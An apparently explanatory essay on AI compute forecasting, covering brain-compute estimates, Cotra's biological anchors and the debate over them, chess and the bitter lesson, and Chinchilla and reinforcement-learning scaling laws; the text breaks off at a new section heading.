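AI hardware performance has not flattened. Somala of Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year. Shalf correctly expected designers to turn to specialized circuits and better packaging, but described the boost from GPUs as "a one-time jump in performance". AI has instead had several jumps, each from a different source. The slowdown Shalf predicted may still come, because lower precision and matrix units can contribute little more.

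### What chip designers expect next

Designers are more optimistic than these limits might suggest, though they don't expect the gains to come from transistors. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), written by some thirty researchers from universities and companies, sets a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient in ten years. It proposes stacking memory and processors in three dimensions, linking chips with light instead of electrical signals, and designing models and hardware together. If chip efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would be only 29 times more efficient by then. The remaining factor of about 35 would have to come from faster hardware progress or from AI models that need less computation, and the paper counts on both.

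An even bolder conjecture came from a dinner for 20 computer architects and AI researchers in San Francisco in April 2026. The group thought the world could be doing 10,000 times more AI inference in five years (Wright, Dean, Hill and Patterson, on the blog Computer Architecture Today, 2026). The increase would combine a factor of 50 from better algorithms, 50 from hardware and systems, and 4 from more data centers.

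The fiftyfold hardware factor is hard to reconcile with the record, because at 49% a year, performance per dollar would grow only about sevenfold in five years. The group expects AI to speed up chip design, which would make it practical to build chips for much narrower purposes. That could help most with memory, because designers have so far built AI chips mainly for training and then adapted them for inference. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, write that no GPU or Google AI chip had yet been designed solely to run language models. A chip built for that job could trade some arithmetic speed, which a small batch barely uses, for more memory bandwidth. But it would still need HBM or a substitute, and memory makers would have to produce enough of it.

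## Did matching the brain's estimated computing power produce human-level AI?

Matching the brain's estimated computing power did not by itself produce human-level AI. Supercomputers passed the best-known estimate in 2005, but AI remained poor at seeing, reading and conversation for years afterward. It became broadly capable only in the early 2020s, when developers began using about as many operations to train one model as a brain may perform in thirty years. Researchers still disagree about whether this match is more than a coincidence.

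The argument linking hardware to AI starts from the idea that a brain does some number of operations per second, its brain-equivalent computing power. According to this argument, forecasters can project when cheap computers will reach that speed. Engineers will then find programs that use the speed about as well as the brain does, and human-level AI will follow. The earlier sections tested the hardware projections. The estimate of the brain's speed and the step from speed to intelligence are weaker than those projections.

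### Moravec's estimate

Nobody can look up the brain's speed on a data sheet, so Moravec started from a part of the nervous system whose job computers could already do. The retina, at the back of the eye, does more than detect light. Its layers of neurons pick out edges and movement and send the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibers, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

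100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), the unit used at the time. The whole brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling by volume gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

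Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte. That gives the brain 100 terabytes of memory, or one byte for each instruction per second in his estimate of its computing power. The ratio in computers had been about the same since the 1940s, and Moravec took this agreement as a sign that both estimates were sound.

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. AI programs in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS, so reaching that level required a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. That would take until about 2016 if speed doubled every 12 months, 2024 at 18 months and 2033 at 24 months. Moravec thought the doubling time was then 12 months, so his date allowed for a slowdown.

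Scaling from retina to brain is the shakiest step because it assumes that every cubic centimeter of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic centimeter of retina. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would lower the estimate a hundredfold, to 10^12. His 1988 estimate was 10^13. He later switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes, as he explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

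Moravec tested his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do that, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the two players were evenly matched. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and almost any other would have sounded as plausible. The comparison also depends on how good the chess program is. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament at grandmaster level on a mobile phone while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. The same reasoning would put the brain at about 10^10 instructions per second, ten thousand times lower than Moravec's estimate.

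### Other estimates

| Forecaster | Operations per second | Method | When hardware would get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | 10^14 | Scales up the retina by volume | Home computers before 2030 |
| Gray (1999) | 10^14 | Cites "various experiments and measures" | Supercomputers were already within a factor of 30 |
| Bostrom (1998) | 10^14 to 10^17 | Moravec's figure as the minimum; a count of all signals between neurons as the maximum | Supercomputers in 2004–08 for the minimum, 2015–24 for the maximum |
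| Kurzweil (2001) | 2 × 10^16 | 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second | A $1,000 computer in 2023 |
| Carlsmith (2020) | 10^15 is probably enough | Compares four methods | No date |

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated the maximum estimate of the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded down. He thought the true figure was probably lower because many neurons often fire together to carry one message.

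Joseph Carlsmith wrote the most thorough of these estimates for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brain's signals, scaled up estimates for regions such as the retina, applied Landauer's limit to the brain's energy use, and looked at how much its parts communicate. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be needed. Much of the difference between his estimate and Bostrom's maximum comes from his assumption that an average neuron fires at most about once a second, rather than 100 times.

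The table's estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 1,000, but because hardware improves exponentially, this shifts the expected date of matching it by only ten to twenty years. Forecasters could therefore disagree about the brain and still expect the hardware within the same few decades.

### Gray's puzzle

Gray noticed an apparent problem with the argument that enough computing power would produce intelligence. The biggest computers of 1999 already had about a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for the brain. He joked that if speed was what mattered, people should start seeing intelligence in supercomputers "any day now", but nobody was seeing any.

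Gray compared this with a calculation about genes. He took the human genome to have about a billion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code (it actually has about three billion). He estimated that 90% of them were junk, that chimpanzees shared 90% of the rest, and that all people shared 90% of what remained. That leaves a million letters to distinguish one person from another, few enough to fit on a floppy disk. Yet babies clearly differ by more than a megabyte. Gray thought both calculations were correct and concluded that "we are missing something very fundamental".

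Despite the puzzle, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test within fifty years, because computers were approaching the power of simple brains. In his version of the test, a computer has to fool a judge at least 30% of the time in five minutes of questioning. A computer did this in about half the time he had allowed. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

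The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar doubt in an exchange published with Moravec's paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). He pointed out that researchers in several branches of AI blamed slow progress on their programs' lack of knowledge. If the researchers were right, there was no reason to expect AI to improve in step with processors. Moravec thought AI had been waiting for hardware, a claim tested in the next section.

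### When did computers pass the estimates?

| Estimate | First supercomputer to pass it | First consumer graphics card to pass it | AI when the supercomputer arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec, Gray) | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | 2018 at 16 bits, 2025 at 32 bits | A car drove itself 132 miles across a desert |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | Roadrunner, 2008 | 2025, at 4 bits only | Programs filtered spam and recommended films |
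| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | Tianhe-2, 2013 | None yet | Neural networks had begun to label photographs well |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's maximum) | Summit, 2018 | None yet | Programs beat the best Go players but could not hold a long conversation |

The supercomputer dates use the 64-bit Linpack test. Both of Bostrom's date ranges were correct, and Moravec's forecast for home computers came true early. NVIDIA's RTX 2080 Ti, which cost $1,199 in 2018, had a peak of just over 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Low precision seems a fair basis for comparison, since Bostrom assumed that each signal in the brain carries only 5 bits. Kurzweil's date was too early, since the fastest gaming card on sale in 2023 cost $1,599 and was about 60 times too slow at 16 bits.

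Home computers now have the computing speed Moravec thought was needed to match the brain, but far less memory than he thought was needed. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of the 100 terabytes he thought a brain held. Five large hard drives could store the rest for under $3,000, but a computer would take 22 hours to read them once, while Moravec's ratio of memory to computing speed implied that it should take one second.

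Supercomputers did not produce human-level AI when they reached the brain's estimated computing power. In a note added to his paper in October 2005, Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, although Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. He reported none in 2008 either.

One possible explanation is that nobody used those machines for AI. Moravec had predicted this, asking why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He expected AI researchers to wait for cheap hardware. His prediction held in 2005, but in the 2020s AI companies built the world's most expensive computers. One of them, Colossus 2, has a peak 16-bit speed 15 million times Moravec's estimate for a human brain.

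A lack of computing power also can't explain why progress came when it did. AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, was trained on two gaming graphics cards with a combined peak of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Researchers could have rented that much computing power years earlier, but they lacked a large set of labeled images and methods for training networks with many layers.

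### Running a mind and training one

A brain's speed in operations per second is an estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind that already exists. It doesn't include the work of producing that mind. An adult brain has had decades of experience, and a computer program needs some equivalent.

The 70-billion-parameter language model from the previous section needs about 140 billion operations per token. The biggest computers of 1999 did about 3.3 trillion operations per second, by Gray's figures, and could have a terabyte of memory. Counting only arithmetic, one of them could have run the model at more than twenty tokens a second, several times faster than people talk. The model would have astonished people who used it in 1999, though it is not a human-level mind.

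Training it would have been another matter. Each token of training text takes about six operations per parameter, and Meta trained its model of this size on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The 1999 machine would have needed about 60,000 years. This largely solves Gray's puzzle. Supercomputers were fast enough to run a remarkable program, but nobody could write it by hand, and every computer was thousands of times too slow to produce it by training. Gray came close to this answer when he complained that programs of the time did very little learning. His puzzle about babies has a similar solution, since much of what makes people different is not in their genes.

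Moravec expected manufacturers to process large training sets on "big computers at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, and then copy the results into every robot. If the robot's computer ran at 10^14 instructions per second, the factory's would run at 10^17. In a year it would do about 3 × 10^24 operations, close to the number Google used to train its language model PaLM in 2022.

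A rough estimate of the work that goes into an adult mind comes from multiplying the brain's speed by its age. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a brain that does 10^15 operations per second does 10^24 in that time. The same sum for each estimate gives a set of thresholds for training compute:

| Brain speed (operations per second) | Operations in 10^9 seconds | First known training run to pass it |
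|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^23 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | PaLM, 2022 |
| 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4, 2023 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, 2025 |

Google published PaLM's size (540 billion parameters) and the amount of data used to train it (780 billion tokens). At about 6 operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. The figures in the last two rows are outside estimates, and GPT-4's figure only roughly equals its threshold.

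These dates fit the history of AI much better than the supercomputer dates do. PaLM could explain jokes and solve more than half of a set of school word problems. ChatGPT followed later in 2022, and GPT-4 passed many professional exams. But AlphaGo Zero passed the lowest threshold five years before PaLM, and it could only play Go. A large number of operations produces general ability only if the training task requires it.

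Although the number of operations matches, the brain and PaLM also use them very differently. Bell and Gray estimate that a person hears about half a megabyte of speech a day, which is about 1.4 billion tokens over 32 years. PaLM processed more than 500 times as many. The brain seems to do far more computing per word than a language model does, though it uses much of that computing for seeing and moving.

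### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned this kind of calculation into a full forecast of when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. She then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much companies would spend. Transformative AI would become feasible once the amount of compute someone could afford reached the amount required.

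Her estimates of the requirement are known as biological anchors:

- **Lifetime.** The operations a brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 before adjustments.
- **Evolution.** The operations performed by all animal nervous systems since they first evolved, about 10^41.
- **Neural networks.** The cost of training a network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. Cotra made three versions, depending on whether the network had to act for seconds, weeks or years before finding out how well it had done.
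- **Genome.** The cost of training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) summarizes the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about human-level AI since the 1990s, thought the brain's computing power was worthless for predicting when such AI would arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) presents his case as an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to predict a date. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation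 just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either would use it.

The computing power needed for AI also depends on how much researchers know. Hardware gets faster while better knowledge reduces the computing power required, and AI arrives when the available power meets that requirement. Forecasters can project hardware speed but have no way to project the requirement, and Yudkowsky compares them to someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

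Yudkowsky thought the estimates were too high, because a good enough designer could match the brain with fewer operations than it uses. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so a brain can do only about 100 steps in a row during a quick act of perception and has to do everything else in parallel, whereas a computer can do billions of steps in a row.

He also tested Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the required computing every two to three years. Applied to the past, this assumption seemed to imply that the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing. But researchers in 2006 had no good way to use that much. A winning entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 models because making one model bigger didn't help enough.

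Cotra answered in the comments that her requirement for a given year assumes a good team gets almost unlimited money for computing and then has two to five years to work out how to use it. She thought such a team could have matched GPT-type models a couple of years early with somewhat more computing, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more. This makes her assumption more reasonable but almost impossible to test, since nobody has ever run such a project.

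Carl Shulman, another researcher who studies AI forecasts, defended the emphasis on hardware. He argued that the computing power used for AI had grown by many factors of ten, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few, so forecasters should give the most weight to the input that changed most. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the claim that the method "never works". He thought forecasts based on the brain had done fairly well compared with the alternatives, and said that Yudkowsky needed to name a method with a better record.

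### What did Moravec predict in 1988?

Yudkowsky's main example of the method failing is Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*. In the dialogue, Moravec predicts human-level AI "in 2010 or thereabouts", when supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second. If that was the prediction, the method failed badly, because supercomputers reached that speed in 2002, with Japan's Earth Simulator, and human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

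In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have updated his argument by 1998, after ten more years had made his earlier prediction look less likely. Christiano replied that this probably misread the 1988 book, in which Moravec predicted that enough computing power for a humanlike machine would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Another commenter quoted the book's phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028.

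Moravec's own accounts support the critics. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalls that in *Mind Children* he expected humanlike performance from $10,000 personal computers in forty years. The 2010 date was for the hardware alone, in a machine he didn't expect anyone to use for AI.

Moravec later allowed more time for software as well. A year after forecasting the hardware for the 2020s, he predicted in *Rise of the Robots* that the first machines to rival human intelligence would arrive in 2050. His forecasts for AI therefore range from about 2028 to 2050, and neither date has passed. Yudkowsky's forecasting was no better. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human control, as he acknowledges in the dialogue.

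### How the anchors have fared

By 2026 Cotra's median forecast of 2052 looked too late to most people who follow the subject. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, mainly blames her estimate of growth in effective compute, which combines the growth of training compute with the gains from better algorithms. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later measurements put it at 10.7-fold. She had been fairly accurate about spending and hardware prices, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved about threefold a year. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

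Such an error matters a great deal over a long distance. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and Cotra's target as about twelve factors of ten. At 3.6-fold a year, crossing it takes 22 years. At 10.7-fold it takes 12, which would bring the date forward to about 2032. (Cotra's own date was later than 22 years would suggest, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after a while.)

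Alexander also thinks progress has been smoother than Yudkowsky expected. In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-type models would stop improving at around the level he imagined for GPT-4. The best models are now far beyond GPT-4, though developers have added other methods, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) counts these additions as the kind of change that Yudkowsky said would upset the forecast. Alexander considers them too small to count.

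Criticism of the anchors themselves is more damaging. More than 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this has nothing to do with how hard it is to build AI, and that a method that produces such a number deserves little trust elsewhere. Alexander had already argued that removing the highest and lowest anchors barely changes the result. That shows the evolution anchor had little effect on the result, but not that the middle anchors are any more reliable.

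David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), found a more specific problem with Cotra's judgment that the AI of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons between human technology and nature, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although AI methods in those years would be completely different. This supports Yudkowsky's point that nobody can work out from biology how much computing a particular method needs.

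Correcting the growth rate gives an accurate date only if Cotra's target was also about right, and it may have been much too high. The target was about 10^35 operations, twelve factors of ten above the 10^23 used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The largest known training runs of early 2025 used a few times 10^26. If algorithms improved threefold each year, each of those operations would be equivalent to about 240 in 2020, for a total of around 10^29. That is a millionth of the target, yet models trained with that much computing already wrote working software and solved difficult mathematics problems. The lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%, was much closer to that level.

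## How does more computing power make AI more capable?

More computing power lets an AI program examine more possibilities before it answers and learn from more examples before anyone uses it. The gains are dependable, but in chess, and later in language models, each step of improvement has needed several times as much computing as the step before. Extra power helps only if researchers have a method that can use it, and they took decades to find such methods.

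### Was AI starved of computing power?

In 1998, Moravec argued that AI had achieved so little in its first few decades because its researchers had not been given faster computers. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second.

Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) attributes how little speed AI programs gained before the 1990s to shrinking budgets. AI laboratories used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million computers in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Each time, researchers got about the same speed for a tenth of the price. By the 1990s many of them were using ordinary personal computers, which could hardly get cheaper, so better chips made their programs faster. AI programs had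 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

AI improved over the same years. In the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text, but programmers had to write detectors for the parts of each letter by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996, the program EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years, and few researchers would have waited that long to find out whether it worked.

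EQP shows how a slow computer can hold research back. The general match in timing is weaker evidence, because memory and digitized text also became much more plentiful in the 1990s, and statistical methods improved. To separate these causes, Moravec needed a branch of AI that had always had fast computers. Chess was the obvious choice, because IBM, Cray and other companies had provided their best machines for the publicity.

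### What chess gained from speed

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. If each player has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead (counting both sides) means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means scoring a million. Each extra move takes ten times as much computing, so a computer that is a thousand times faster can look only three moves further ahead in the same time.

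Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The difference between two ratings predicts the stronger player's share of the points:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

In the Elo rating system for chess, a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76%. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. The programs used 38% more computing power each year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth corresponds to about 34 points a year, nearly all of their average annual gain of 37.6 points.

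These figures are weaker evidence for Moravec's view than they seem, because programmers were also improving their methods over the same period. A program from 1990 had both more speed and better methods than one from 1970, so the comparison overstates the effect of speed.

A cleaner test varies the amount of search while keeping the program the same. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural network for 2.5 days on eight GPUs, using only games it played against itself. The trained network then used different amounts of search per move in 100-game matches against restricted versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program.

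| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search alone added nearly 1,600 points, but each tenfold increase added less than the one before. (The ratings are on a scale for chess programs, so they aren't exactly comparable with human ratings.) In the historical data, by contrast, strength rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase. New ideas may have made up for the shrinking returns to speed.

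### What chess gained from ideas

IBM's Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch by 3.5–2.5 in 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes what the team changed between the matches. They more than doubled the number of chess chips, from 216 to 480, and the machine examined about twice as many positions per second. But they had decided that its search was already good enough, and they spent "the vast majority" of their time on the evaluation function, the part that scores positions. It grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, covering things such as pinned pieces and the king's safety.

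At 242 points per tenfold increase in speed, doubling the speed adds about 73 points. The change in the match score corresponds to a gain of about 180. Six games are far too few to measure strength accurately, but the difference between the two figures fits the team's view that no single factor explained the win.

Later programmers got much more out of the same hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. A 486 ran at about 70 MIPS, while Moravec rated Deep Blue's chess chips as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about 40,000 times more. The estimate comes from slowing down a modern computer that had more memory than a 486 would have had, so the true gain from better programming is probably somewhat smaller.

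The improvement continued after computers had overtaken people. *PAWN* (2026) gives the original Stockfish a rating of 2,747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,692. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts rating gains into equivalent gains in speed with the formula

speed-up = e^(rating gain ÷ 143)

By this formula, the 945 points that Stockfish gained from better software match the gain from a computer about 740 times faster, provided the two ratings are comparable. The true figure could be higher, because the formula assumes that extra speed helps a strong program as much as it helps a weak one.

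Some of these ideas also depended on computing power. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by playing large numbers of games on volunteers' computers, and they keep it only if the program wins more often. One of the biggest improvements came in 2020, when they began using a small neural network to score positions. Training that network also took a lot of computing.

Chess therefore supports a weaker claim than Moravec's. With the ideas of 1997, a program needed a very fast machine to beat the world champion, and 1 MIPS would not have been enough. Better ideas later reduced the computing power needed by a factor of thousands. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware in areas including chess and Go. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Grace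 considered these estimates optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from chess and similar cases that general methods which use more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers often build their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and eventually a simpler method with far more computing does better. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that can keep making use of more computation.

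The essay's other examples follow the same pattern. In a DARPA speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Go programs improved greatly once they combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In image recognition, neural networks that learned from examples replaced programs with hand-designed rules for finding edges and shapes.

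Deep Blue is an awkward example for this argument because it contained a great deal of human knowledge. Its designers set most of the evaluation function's weights by hand, grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions, and the machine also consulted a database of 700,000 games. Chess fits Sutton's lesson better after 2017, two decades after the match he cites, when DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish with an evaluation it had learned entirely from its own games. Stockfish later adopted learned evaluation too.

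The argument is also little help in finding a method that benefits from more computing. Many general methods don't, including the ones behind the winning entry in the film-rating contest mentioned earlier. Even successful general methods have some knowledge built in. Convolution, which Sutton mentions approvingly, builds in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture.

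DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the lesson has held for seventy years but asks which problems it covers. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every result. Nobody can run a company or a court case a million times to see which decisions work.

Sutton's argument also relies on computing becoming exponentially cheaper. Thompson and colleagues found that steady improvement takes exponentially more computing in weather forecasting and protein folding as well as in games. They warn that if prices stop falling, the cost of each further gain will grow exponentially too. AI companies have put off this problem by spending much more, which is the subject of the next section.

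### How training turns computing into lower error

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. After each batch of text, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. For each token, making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

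A developer with a fixed amount of computing power must choose between training a larger model and using more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make the model larger. With ten times as much, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 400 models and found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. During training, a model's parameters are adjusted in steps that get smaller over time, and the earlier study had shrunk these steps on the same schedule for runs of every length. This made short runs look worse than necessary, and so made extra text look less useful.

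To check their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but it learned from 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and beat Gopher by over seven percentage points.

They also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and number of training tokens D:

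L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text.

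The first published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training results from the positions and colors of dots in one of the original paper's graphs, then fitted the formula again. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected constants give about 20. The original authors confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants.

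*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes a third fit, based on 217 of the smaller runs, which gives different values from the other two. The table compares all three fits at Chinchilla's size and then with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, which takes a hundred times as much compute.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 correction | 2026 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.905 |
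| A | 406 | 482 | about 511 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | about 14,100 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.351 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.459 |
| Loss with 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.921 | 1.974 | 2.023 |
| Loss with 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.806 | 1.886 | 1.954 |
| Improvement | 0.115 | 0.088 | 0.069 |

With the 2024 constants, the calculation before the increase is

1.817 + 482 ÷ (70 billion)^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ (1.4 trillion)^0.366 = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

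Increasing N and D tenfold shrinks the last two terms to 0.037 and 0.032. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and no amount of compute could raise it above 16.2%.

Small differences in loss can matter a great deal, so a hundredfold increase in computing power can help more than the small drop in loss suggests. The same formula predicts a loss of about 2.000 for Gopher, only 0.026 worse than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla did much better on MMLU. A better grasp of arithmetic or chemistry lowers the loss only slightly because it affects few tokens, and most of the rest are easy to predict or depend on chance.

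A more serious problem is that the three values of E differ by more than the improvement any of the fits predicts, so developers can't reliably use the formula to estimate how close they are to the limit. In every fit, though, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only a few percent.

### What has changed since Chinchilla

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined an inconsistency in how the original Chinchilla paper counted parameters and found that its key conclusions hold under three different ways of counting. Researchers still widely use the original paper's fitting method, although *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines how hard it is to determine one set of constants when several fit the data about equally well.

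However, developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. The ratio does not account for the cost of running the finished model. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter.

The corrected formula shows why this makes sense. It gives a model of that size, trained on that much text, a loss of 1.930. With the same training compute, a model of about 230 billion parameters would reach 1.920. The larger model is slightly better, but it needs more than three times as much computing for every token it writes. For a model with millions of users, the smaller one is usually the better choice. (These figures assume Llama 3 learns as efficiently as Chinchilla did, which is unlikely to be exactly true.)

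AI companies have also added two uses of compute that the formula doesn't cover: reinforcement learning after the model has learned from text, and longer reasoning when someone uses the model.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and a program scores its answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored well. The model can learn from its own successful attempts, so nobody has to write an example answer for each problem.

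Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how this improves with compute. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training and had the model try each of these 16 times at regular intervals. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

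gain = (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^s)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has reached half of its possible gain, and s controls how steep the curve is. If s is 1, a model that has used ten times M has reached 91% of its possible gain, so the next tenfold increase can add at most the remaining 9%.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and correctly forecast the results up to 100,000. The curve leveled off at a ceiling of 61% for their best method and lower for several widely used ones. One small change, using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones, so a laboratory that could do only short runs might choose the wrong method.

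### More computing at run time

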